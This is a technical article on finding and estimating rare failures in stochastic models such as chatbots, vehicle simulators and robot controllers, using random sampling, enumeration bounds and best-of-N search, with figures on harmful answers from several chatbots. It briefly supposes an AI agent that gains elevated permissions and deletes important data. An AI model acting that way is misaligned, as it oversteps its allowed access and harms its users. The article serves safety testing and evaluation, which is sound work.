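# Finding rare failures in stochastic sequential models: random sampling and gradient-based search

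## How step-by-step random models work and what counts as a rare failure

A stochastic sequential model is a computer program that builds its output one step at a time and leaves part of each step to chance. Chatbots work this way, as do many traffic and aircraft simulators and some robot-arm controllers. Two runs on the same input will usually give different results, and a tiny share of those results may be failures. A chatbot might give dangerous advice once in a million answers, or a simulated truck might hit a car once in a billion merges. Running the program a few hundred times will probably reveal no such failures, so engineers need better ways to find them before the public encounters them.

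### Text, one token at a time

A language model is the easiest example to follow. It takes a piece of text, called the prefix, and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for". The next token is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33, and less likely words share the rest. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the prefix and computes new probabilities. If it drew "all", the next token is "the" with probability 0.77 and "of" with probability 0.02. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit. These models are called autoregressive because each new token depends on the ones before it.

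To get the probability of a longer stretch of text, multiply. "All the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, about 0.34, and "all of" has 0.44 × 0.02, a little under 0.01. For an input x and an output y made of L tokens, the general rule is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1}),$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything that came before it.

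A rollout is one complete run of the model, from the starting input to the end. All the sequences the model could produce form an output tree that branches at every step, and a rollout is one path from the trunk to a tip. The tree has far too many paths to list, and any single long answer, even an ordinary one, has a tiny probability. A failure is therefore rare only if the total probability of all the failing paths is small.

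A setting called temperature changes how the program draws. The network first produces a raw number for each token, its logit, and a formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, the likeliest word has probability 0.44 at τ = 1, 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. The least likely word, which matters more for rare failures, has probability 0.08 at τ = 1, but the formula gives it only about four in a hundred million at τ = 0.1. A failure probability therefore depends on the model's settings as well as the model itself. Users cannot always choose those settings. Anthropic, for example, rejects any non-default temperature on its Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models.

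At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, which in principle removes chance, but it can still fail. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports non-zero failure rates for fixed prompts at every temperature in its first round of tests, including 0, though the rates rose with temperature.

### Simulators and diffusion models

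An aircraft simulator can also be a step-by-step random model. The one in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) models an encounter between aircraft in one-second steps, covering what the sensors detect, what the collision avoidance system advises, how the pilots respond and how the aircraft then move. Each rollout is one whole encounter. Engineers call random events such as sensor errors disturbances, and these correspond to token draws in text. In the notation of *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021), the next state is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state of the simulated world at step t and $x_t$ is the disturbance.

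Diffusion models start from a vector of random numbers, the latent noise, and refine it over a series of steps into an image or, in robotics, a short sequence of movements. Some versions add more randomness along the way. With the deterministic method that is now standard in robot control, the starting noise is the controller's only source of randomness (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026, *You've Got a Golden Ticket*), so the same observation and the same noise always produce the same action. A robot normally draws new noise every time it needs a new action, so one rollout of a whole task uses many noise vectors.

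Latent noise is the set of numbers that the model transforms, whereas a seed is only a label for a set of random choices. Computers rarely use true randomness. Instead, a pseudorandom generator turns the seed, a single starting integer, into a long stream of numbers that look random. A program repeats the same rollout if the seed, software and hardware behaviour are all the same. For the aircraft problem, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a search that works entirely by feeding seeds to the simulator's generators, because controlling every sensor and pilot directly would be too complicated.

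### Defining the failure

Failure must be defined before anyone can search for it. The failure indicator, written Φ, is a rule that returns 1 if a rollout shows the failure and 0 if it does not. Aviation has an unusually precise definition of a near mid-air collision, which occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

The failure probability μ is the chance that one rollout of the unaltered model, on a fixed input, shows the failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write it as the average value of the indicator, which amounts to adding up the probabilities of all the failing paths:

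$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[\Phi(y)] = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\Phi(y)$$

Harm in a text answer can't be measured directly, so a judge, which may be a person, a program or another trained model, has to decide whether an answer is harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a trained classifier that grades answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted anything from 0.75 upwards as harmful. A different cut-off would have given a different μ for the same model. When failures are rare, even a small rate of judging errors can produce more false alarms than real failures. If the true μ is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in ten thousand, a million rollouts would yield about a hundred false alarms for each real failure.

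A score carries more information than the indicator because it measures how close a rollout came to failure. In collision problems, the score is usually the miss distance, the smallest gap between the vehicles during the rollout. Two rollouts without a collision both get Φ = 0, but the vehicles may have missed each other by a mile in one and by a few feet in the other, and a search can use that difference. Good scores are harder to find for language. Yang and colleagues point out that whether an AI agent deleted important data is a clear yes-or-no question, even when there is no natural way to measure progress towards the deletion.

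### What a gradient needs

Some searches use a gradient, which gives the rate at which a computation's result changes as each adjustable number in it changes. The search can then shift all the numbers at once in a promising direction instead of trying changes to see what happens. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a robot controller's planned movement ended about 6 cm from a target point for each of 64 random starting noises. A gradient search over the noise then found one for which the movement reached the target. The target was a useful movement, but the method doesn't require it to be.

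Computing those slopes requires access to the model's internals. For a neural network, that means its weights, the trained numbers that determine what it computes, which developers release for open-weight models and withhold for closed ones. For a simulator, it means code that a computer can differentiate from start to finish. Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs has a black box and cannot compute exact gradients. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, treated a commercial truck's driving software as a black box and connected their search to it from outside.

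Even with full access to the model, a gradient-based search cannot use the failure indicator directly. The indicator jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. Drawing a token is also a jump. Gradient methods therefore need a surrogate, a differentiable quantity that stands in for the indicator. Yang and colleagues imagine an agent that obtains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate that rewarded only the command would also favour harmless attempts made without the permissions, and the indicator would then have to filter those out.

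### Where failures come from

Sometimes an unusual input causes the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, isolated this case by running small language models at temperature 0, so that the output involved no chance, and drawing the inputs at random. The target outputs appeared for between one input in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, are also unusual inputs that cause failures, but people search for them deliberately.

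Random sampling can produce a failure without any unusual input. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak wording, and collected 10,000 answers to each request from each of five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random draws per request, the same model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the same requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

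The environment can also change between testing and use. Users may start asking about different things, or a truck's sensors may be noisier than the simulator assumed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) separates this problem from that of scale. A test can miss failures because deployment differs from the test, or just because deployment is so much larger. A changed environment can make rare inputs common, and in a simulator it changes the odds of each disturbance and therefore μ.

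In practice these causes mix. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. It still helps to separate the causes, and the methods relevant here deal mainly with unlucky random draws. They hold the input and the environment fixed and examine what chance alone can produce.

### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

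Finding one failing rollout and estimating μ are different tasks, but it is easy to do the first and believe you have done the second. Corso and colleagues list them separately, with a third task between them, finding the most likely failure.

A simulated car checks the road six times as it approaches an obstacle. Each check independently misses the obstacle with probability 0.1. A search program takes control of the sensor and forces all six checks to miss, and the car crashes. What is μ?

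The failure probability μ depends on how many checks must miss to cause a crash, which can't be determined from a single crash. If the car crashes only when all six checks miss, μ is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If any three misses are enough, μ is about 0.016, nearly 16,000 times higher. In both cases, the search returns the same crash, in which all six checks miss, and that crash has probability one in a million. This probability is only a lower bound on μ, because other failing paths could account for almost none of μ or almost all of it.

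Warner and colleagues simulated a truck with random errors in its estimate of where a nearby vehicle was. In 2,000 ordinary runs, which took about 26 hours, the truck never collided. The team then trained a program to choose the errors, and the truck collided in 94.6% of 300 runs. That figure measures how often the search succeeded, not how often the truck would crash under ordinary errors. A second search method produced collisions in only 3.1% of its runs, but it used far more probable errors, so its few crashes are arguably more worrying.

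The simplest way to estimate μ is random sampling, which means drawing independent rollouts from the unaltered model and taking the share that fail. A small sample can estimate this average well but still miss many of the prompts that can produce failures. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), five answers per prompt from one language model gave an average unsafe share of 7.50% across all prompts. With 150 answers per prompt, the share was almost the same, at 7.54%, but the number of prompts seen to fail at least once rose from 771 to 1,554. The smaller sample had therefore missed about half of these prompts.

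An engineer repairing a fault needs an example of the failure to study. A regulator or a company deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs to know how often it fails, and a single alarming example is a poor substitute. Neither finding examples nor estimating frequency proves that a system is safe, because, as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes, neither necessarily covers every possible scenario.

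### One in a million, a million times a day

Suppose a service handles a million runs a day and each fails with probability μ = 10⁻⁶. The expected number of failures is one a day, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. About 37% of days will have no failures, and about 26% will have two or more. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the 63% and the expected count of one as approximately equal, but that approximation is accurate only when the expected count is well below one.

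Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues, while deployed language models handle billions a day. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 0.1% chance of showing this failure at least once. With the same μ, a billion runs a day would produce about a thousand failures.

In real traffic, runs start from different inputs, each with its own μ, so the expected number of failures is the sum of these probabilities. One failure a day could come from a million inputs that each fail one time in a million, or from a thousand inputs that each fail one time in a thousand while the other 999,000 never fail. Jones and colleagues find that the risk often comes from the worst few queries, as in the second case, where a developer who can identify the thousand inputs knows what to fix.

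## What the number of possible outputs does and does not do to random sampling

Suppose a developer takes one of those thousand inputs and wants to see it fail. The amount of random sampling this takes depends on μ, not on the size of the output tree, and a huge tree can have a large or small μ. In their abstract, Yang and colleagues say that the space of possible runs is "combinatorially vast" and that random sampling takes too much computation. Both statements are true of the failures they study, but sampling takes that much computation because μ is small, not because the space is vast.

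### Counting the outputs

If a model chooses among V tokens at each of L steps, it can produce V^L different sequences. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) draws the full tree for three symbols (a, b and c) and three steps. It has 3³ = 27 paths, and in four of them the first a arrives at the third step. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model that is popular for experiments because it takes little compute to run, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It can produce about 10^47 different sequences in ten steps and about 10^235 in fifty.

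Almost all of these are gibberish that the model would practically never write. Entropy gives a more useful count, because it weighs each output by its probability:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\ln p(y \mid x)$$

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. An entropy of H nats is the uncertainty of a choice among e^H equally likely outputs. For a fair die, H is ln 6 and e^H is 6. A model that averages half a nat per token has an entropy of 500 nats over 1,000 tokens, so its effective tree has e^500, or about 10^217, outputs. This corresponds to only e^0.5, or about 1.65, equally likely choices per token.

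Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call this last figure the branching factor. They found that the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot typically reduces it by a factor of two to five, and in one case reduced it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. On science and mathematics questions, with settings that excluded unlikely tokens, six models had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35. Even 1.23 choices per token gives about 10^90 effective outputs over 1,000 tokens.

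The effective count, e^H, can be much smaller than the number of outputs needed to cover most of the probability. If a model gives one fixed refusal half the time and otherwise picks evenly among a million other answers, its e^H is 2,000, but it takes about 980,000 different answers to cover 99% of the probability. Entropy is also almost unaffected by rare failures. Removing failing outputs with a total probability of one in a million from a model with an entropy of 500 nats would usually change the entropy by less than a thousandth of a nat. Two models with effective trees of the same size can therefore have very different values of μ.

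### Why the count drops out

Each rollout in random sampling follows one path through the tree, and the model picks paths in proportion to their probability. The chance that a rollout fails is therefore the total probability of the failing paths, which is μ by definition, whether there are three such paths or 10^40. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as accurate in India as in Iceland. Random sampling works the same way on an aircraft simulator whose sensor errors are continuous, even though it has infinitely many possible encounters.

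The chance that N independent rollouts all avoid the failure is (1 − μ)^N, so

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1-\mu)^N.$$

For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, set (1 − μ)^N equal to 0.05 and solve for N:

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\mu)} \approx \frac{3}{\mu}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − μ) is close to −μ when μ is small. Finding a one-in-a-million failure therefore takes about three million rollouts.

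The same equation shows that N rollouts will produce at least one failure with a probability of over 95% if μ is above about 3/N. When N rollouts produce no failure, statisticians therefore use 3/N as a 95% upper confidence limit on μ. After a thousand runs without a failure, μ could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million runs a day. The limit assumes that the rollouts are independent and that the judge detects every failure. Without the limit, the raw estimate of zero is close to useless because, as Wu and Hilton point out, a sample average that is almost always 0 cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

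Estimating μ takes more rollouts than finding one failure. The share of rollouts that fail has a standard error of √(μ(1 − μ)/N), and dividing by μ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{N}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\mu}}$$

Nμ is the expected number of failures, so precision depends on how many failures you collect. You need about 100 failures for a relative error of 10%, and 10,000 for 1%. In one setting, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small 512,000 times and found a μ of 8.59 × 10⁻⁵ for text that crossed a strict profanity threshold, which works out to 44 failures. The formula gives a relative error of 1/√44, or about 15%, and they report 15.07%.

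| μ | Rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Rollouts for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100 billion |

Even very large samples can give imprecise estimates. To get reference values for their rare outputs, Wu and Hilton ran each small model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. For an output with a probability of one in a billion, the rarest they considered, a sample of that size is expected to contain about four hits, which gives a relative error of nearly 50%. Most projects could not run the 10¹¹ rollouts in the bottom row of the table. On the graphics processor that Yang and colleagues used, ten tokens from GPT-2 Small took 0.0046 seconds, so 10¹¹ rollouts of that length would take a single processor almost 15 years.

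None of these formulas contains V^L, the number of possible sequences. Yang and colleagues calculated how many rollouts random sampling would need for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. For groups of ten events with μ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the geometric mean was 87 million rollouts at 10 tokens, 77 million at 30 and 92 million at 50. The small differences arise because each group contains different events. From 10 to 50 tokens, the number of possible sequences grew from 10^47 to 10^235. The rollout counts come from a formula, not experiments, so they illustrate the argument but do not test it.

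Testers can sometimes beat the 1/√(Nμ) limit by recording more than whether each rollout failed. Yang and colleagues estimated the probability μ that GPT-2 Small would write a particular token anywhere in its output. At every step, the model computes a probability for that token, even if it then draws another. They added up these probabilities along each ordinary rollout, stopping if the token appeared. The average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of μ. With about a million rollouts of 50 tokens, they measured a μ of 4 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 0.74%, whereas counting appearances would almost certainly have given zero. But the method works only when one identifiable token completes the failure, which isn't the case for harmful advice because it can take countless forms.

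### What the size of the tree does prevent

An alternative to sampling is to add up the probabilities of all the failing paths, but this is impractical when the tree is large. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that explores as much of the tree as it can. The program keeps a list of unfinished prefixes, takes the most likely one and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. It then adds the extended prefixes to the list and repeats. Whenever it reaches a finished response, a judge labels it. At any point, μ is at least the total probability of the responses labelled failures, and at most that total plus all the probability still unresolved.

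These bounds are certain, unlike any statistical estimate, but they are wide. Wadhwa and colleagues tested responses of at most 32 tokens, and the longer tasks took about two minutes per prompt. When Qwen3-4B continued prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the lower bound on the failure probability averaged 9% and the upper bound 32%. Such bounds are too wide to help with a failure that happens once in a million runs, but they are good enough to identify prompts that fail often. That was the team's aim, and they called a prompt risky if more than 10% of its responses would fail.

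The program certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling program with the same budget of 2,500 model runs. This comparison slightly understates what random sampling can do, because the sampling program also had to produce bounds that hold with certainty. It could count only the probability of the distinct responses it had drawn, so a repeated response added nothing. A tester who accepts a statistical estimate gets more from the same runs. They produce about 78 responses of 32 tokens, enough to estimate a μ of 20% or 30% with a standard error of about five percentage points.

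Enumeration is infeasible for longer outputs. At an entropy of half a nat per token, a typical output of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. A program that works through prefixes in order of probability would run out of time long before it completed an output of that length.

The size of the tree also makes it impossible to calculate how close a half-finished output is to failing. Let g be the probability that the model will end in failure if it continues from a given prefix. At the end of the output, g is just the failure indicator. Before that, it is an average over all the possible next tokens u:

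$$g(y_{1:\ell}) = \sum_{u} p(u \mid x, y_{1:\ell})\; g(y_{1:\ell}\,u), \qquad g(y_{1:L}) = \Phi(y_{1:L})$$

In principle, you can compute g by starting at the leaves of the tree and working back to the root. In the tree with three letters, suppose that a has probability 0.1 at every step and that a run fails if its first a comes at the third step. After two letters that aren't a, g is 0.1. After one letter that isn't a, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Before the first letter, it is 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, which is μ.

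That was easy because the probabilities never changed, so the prefixes bb, bc, cb and cc shared one value of g. A similar shortcut works for a Markov chain, a model in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. In a language model, the next token depends on the whole prefix, so every prefix can have its own value. According to Boyd and colleagues, the work needed to find the exact probability of a particular token K steps ahead grows like K × V² for a Markov chain and like V^(K−1) for an autoregressive model. With GPT-2's vocabulary and ten steps, that is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ operations for the Markov chain and 10⁴² for the autoregressive model. They add that such questions are NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact method for every case is very unlikely.

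If g were known, a program could draw each token with probability proportional to p × g, and every rollout would fail, with the different failures in their natural proportions. But the value of g before the first token is μ, so anyone who could compute g would already know μ. Sampling continuations from a prefix doesn't avoid this problem, because it takes about 3/g of them to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Training a second model to predict g is also difficult because it requires examples of failures, and Yang and colleagues note that ordinary rollouts supply only one for every 1/μ runs.

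A rough score, such as the miss distance between two aircraft, can replace g. The profanity classifier that Yang and colleagues used adds up a weight for each token, so its running total is informative even partway through a sentence. Most failures in language, such as deleting important data, have no such score, so a search has no guidance at most prefixes. Methods that climb through intermediate scores need such a score, but random sampling only requires checking whether each finished output is a failure.

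### How length changes the failure probability

A longer output means a larger tree, but its effect on μ can go either way. Suppose a failure requires the model to make an unlikely choice at six particular steps, each independently with probability 0.05. Then

$$\mu = 0.05^6 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-8},$$

and a 95% chance of seeing the failure takes about 190 million rollouts. A seventh required step would multiply that by 20, to almost four billion.

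Now suppose an agent works for 100,000 steps, and each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure. Then

$$\mu = 1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%,$$

and 30 rollouts are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the agent picks from GPT-2's vocabulary at each step, its output tree has about 10^470,000 paths. The tree for the six-step failure could be as small as 10^28, and random sampling finds that failure millions of times harder to reach.

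The six-step result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Language models tend to continue what they have started. If the first unlikely choice still has probability 0.05 but each of the other five then follows with probability 0.9, μ rises to about 3%, and 100 rollouts will probably show the failure. Multiplying guessed step probabilities is therefore a risky way to conclude that a failure is too rare to worry about.

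For the agent with a constant hazard, the total work is the same whether the tester runs a few long rollouts or many short ones. Thirty rollouts of 100,000 steps and 30,000 rollouts of 100 steps both total three million steps and give a 95% chance of seeing the failure. However, some failures appear only after a long history, for example once an agent has lost track of an early instruction, and the tester would never see those in short rollouts.

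Measurements on real models show that longer outputs can make a failure more or less likely. GPT-2's vocabulary contains some odd tokens that it almost never writes, such as "RandomRedditor". Yang and colleagues' reference values for the chance that this token appears somewhere in the output are 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ over 10 tokens, 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ over 30 and 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ over 50. The chance rises because each extra token is another opportunity for it to appear. In their profanity results, the effect of length depended on the threshold. At a lax threshold, 28% of 10-token outputs counted as profane but only 7% of 50-token outputs did. At the strictest threshold, the longer outputs were about 17 times more likely to count. This is probably because extra ordinary words dilute a single mild swear word, while a very high score takes several swear words, which a 10-token output has little room for. Whether length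 makes a failure rarer can therefore depend on how the judge scores long text.

Longer outputs do predictably increase the computing time of each rollout. For GPT-2 Small, Yang and colleagues measured 0.0046 seconds per rollout for 10 tokens, 0.0138 for 30 and 0.0230 for 50. If μ is the same, sampling 50-token outputs takes as many rollouts as sampling 10-token outputs, but five times as much computing. In models that use all the preceding text to generate each token, as current chatbots do, each new token also takes more computing as the text grows.

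### Decoding settings are part of the model

Developers rarely use a language model's raw probabilities. Besides lowering the temperature, they often cut off the unlikely tokens at each step. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches p, for example 0.9. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, both methods then rescale what remains so that it adds up to 1. If K is the set of tokens kept, the new probabilities are

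$$\tilde{p}(u) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(u)}{\sum_{v \in K} p(v)} & \text{if } u \in K \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Cutting off unlikely tokens can make one failure impossible and another more common. The failure in the earlier example needs six choices of probability 0.05. Say top-p sampling keeps exactly 90% of the probability at every step. If it cuts any of the six tokens, μ is zero and no number of rollouts will find the failure. If it keeps all six, each one's probability rises to about 0.056, and μ nearly doubles.

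A lower temperature has a smoother effect. Suppose that at each of the six steps the other 95% of the probability belongs to a single harmless token. At temperature 0.5, the failing token's probability drops from 0.05 to about 0.0028, and μ drops from 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which makes the failure too rare to find by random sampling. But if the failing token were the more likely one at each step, a lower temperature would make the failure more common.

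Decoding settings can change a model's μ by many orders of magnitude while barely affecting its accuracy, because accuracy describes typical answers and rare failures often depend on exactly the tokens that these settings suppress. Yang, Li and Holtzman tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chatbot, on science and mathematics questions. Its accuracy fell only from 78.5% at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.9 to 75.9% at temperature 1 without truncation. The same change lowered the base model's accuracy from 78.0% to 63.5%.

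High temperatures have the opposite effect. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested prompts that models answered harmlessly when they always chose the most likely token. At temperature 2, between 0.72% and 1.40% of sampled answers to these prompts were harmful. The paper calls this a low risk, which is fair for a single conversation, and few services use a temperature that high. But a service that sampled a million answers a day to such prompts at that temperature would produce at least 7,200 harmful ones.

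A test therefore measures μ only for the decoding settings it used. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) notes that its samples, drawn at temperature 0.8, estimate the model's error rate at that temperature, not the error rate of the unmodified model. It adds that two models with very different error rates can give identical answers when both always take the most likely token. This limitation matters most for open-weight models, whose users can choose any settings. If a developer runs three million rollouts without a failure at top-p 0.9, the 3/N rule limits μ to one in a million at that setting, but sets no limit for someone who downloads the weights and samples from the full distribution.

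## Drawing many samples and keeping the worst

The simplest way to search for a failure on one input is best-of-N sampling, which means running the model many times and looking at the worst result. You fix the input and the decoding settings, draw N independent rollouts, score each one, and check the highest-scoring rollout by hand. For aircraft, the score could be the negative miss distance, so that closer encounters score higher. For text, it is usually a harm rating from a judge. Much of the theory comes from researchers who use the same method to pick a model's best answer.

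Best-of-N sampling needs no access to the model's weights. The rollouts are independent, so a thousand machines can run them in parallel with almost no coordination. Every failure it finds is one the unaltered model produces, so the tester doesn't have to show that a modified model or a forced series of sensor errors is realistic. The batch also provides an estimate of μ without further sampling, as long as the tester counts all the failures and doesn't just keep the worst one.

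The score does not affect which rollouts the model produces, so best-of-N finds a failure only if one of the N random draws is a failure. A 95% chance of finding one still takes about 3/μ rollouts, where μ is the probability that a rollout fails. The score helps afterwards, because a person can read the 20 highest-scoring answers instead of all 10,000.

### How slowly the worst score grows

Let F(s) be the probability that one rollout scores s or less. The highest of N scores is s or less only if all N of them are, so

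$$P(\text{highest score} \le s) = F(s)^N.$$

We can replace each score with its rank u, which runs from 0 for the mildest possible output to 1 for the worst. Random draws have ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the highest of N ranks averages N/(N + 1). The worst of 1,000 rollouts therefore comes from roughly the top thousandth of the model's outputs, whatever the score measures. How bad those outputs are depends on the shape of the score distribution.

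If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance of a score more than s standard deviations above the mean falls roughly like e^(−s²/2). Setting that equal to 1/N gives

$$s \approx \sqrt{2 \ln N},$$

which is 3.7 for a thousand rollouts and 5.3 for a million. These figures are a little high because the approximation leaves out a factor that makes the tail thinner. The exact averages are about 3.2 and 4.9. A thousand times as much sampling therefore raises the worst score by only about 1.6 standard deviations.

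Other distributions behave differently. The table gives the average highest score for a normal distribution, an exponential distribution and a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding s is 1/s².

| N | Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Exponential (multiples of the mean) | Heavy-tailed (multiples of the lowest possible score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
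| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 14.4 | 1,772 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 21.3 | 56,050 |

When scores are normally distributed, a near miss can make a failure seem easier to reach than it is. Suppose a failure requires a score 6 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about one in a billion. After a million rollouts, the worst score is probably close to 4.9, but a 95% chance of reaching 6 takes about three billion rollouts. With heavy-tailed scores, the worst score so far is a poor guide to how bad the next record will be.

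Harm scores for text often fall into separate clusters. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, scored answers from chatbots under attack on a scale of 0 to 1. The answers formed two or three clusters: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. With scores like these, the highest score may barely move for thousands of draws and then jump. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful, a batch of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including a harmful answer, and the other 99% of batches contain no sign that such answers exist. A formula based on the standard deviation of the refusals could not predict the jump.

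### How far selection can shift the odds

Keeping the highest score amounts to sampling from a new distribution that favours bad outputs. Statisticians measure the distance between two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it here, take the outputs that best-of-N keeps, find how many times likelier each one is under best-of-N than under the original model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. For an output of rank u the ratio is Nu^(N−1), if no two outputs have the same score and no single output has much probability. The average is then

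$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This comes to 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 12.8 nats for N = 1,000,000. The ratio itself never exceeds N, which is more useful to a tester. Best-of-1,000 can make an output at most 1,000 times more likely, so each run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of finding a one-in-a-billion failure.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. As N grows, best-of-N almost always returns 1, so the divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps rising. The divergence also levels off when the score records only whether a sample is a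 failure. Once the batch contains a failure, further draws cannot improve the score, so the divergence never exceeds ln(1/μ), which is 13.8 nats when the failure probability μ is one in a million.

Coarse scores have the same weakness in practice. The judge that Angell and colleagues used has only five grades, so after one answer gets the top grade, the next 9,999 can at most tie with it. A tester using such a judge should keep every answer above the cut-off, because choosing one of the tied answers as the "worst" would be arbitrary.

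### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. The table gives the results for all five chatbots in their experiment. A greedy answer is the one a model gives when it always takes the most likely token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
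|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models look almost equally safe under the greedy test, but they differ widely after 10,000 draws. By then, Llama-3.1-8B had answered about 232 of the requests harmfully at least once, and Olmo-3-7B about 56.

The percentages are shares of requests, not failure probabilities. A request counts in the right-hand column whether one answer in 10,000 was harmful or half of them were. For requests that produced no harmful answer, the 3/N rule limits μ to about three in 10,000, which could still mean many harmful answers in a busy service. The team used importance sampling to estimate each request's failure probability with less computation.

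The safety ranking also depended on N. With few draws, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 draws per request the order reversed. A model can fail on more requests yet produce fewer harmful answers overall, so the reversal doesn't establish that Llama-3.1-8B is more dangerous. Suppose model A has μ = 0.01 on 20% of requests and never fails on the others, while model B has μ = 0.01 on 5% of requests and μ = 0.0005 on another 60%. After 100 draws per request, A has failed on about 13% of requests and B on 6%. After 10,000 draws, A has failed on 20% and B on nearly 65%. Yet only about 8 in 10,000 of B's answers are harmful, compared with 20 in 10,000 of A's. A tester should report both the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer in N draws and the share of all answers that are harmful.

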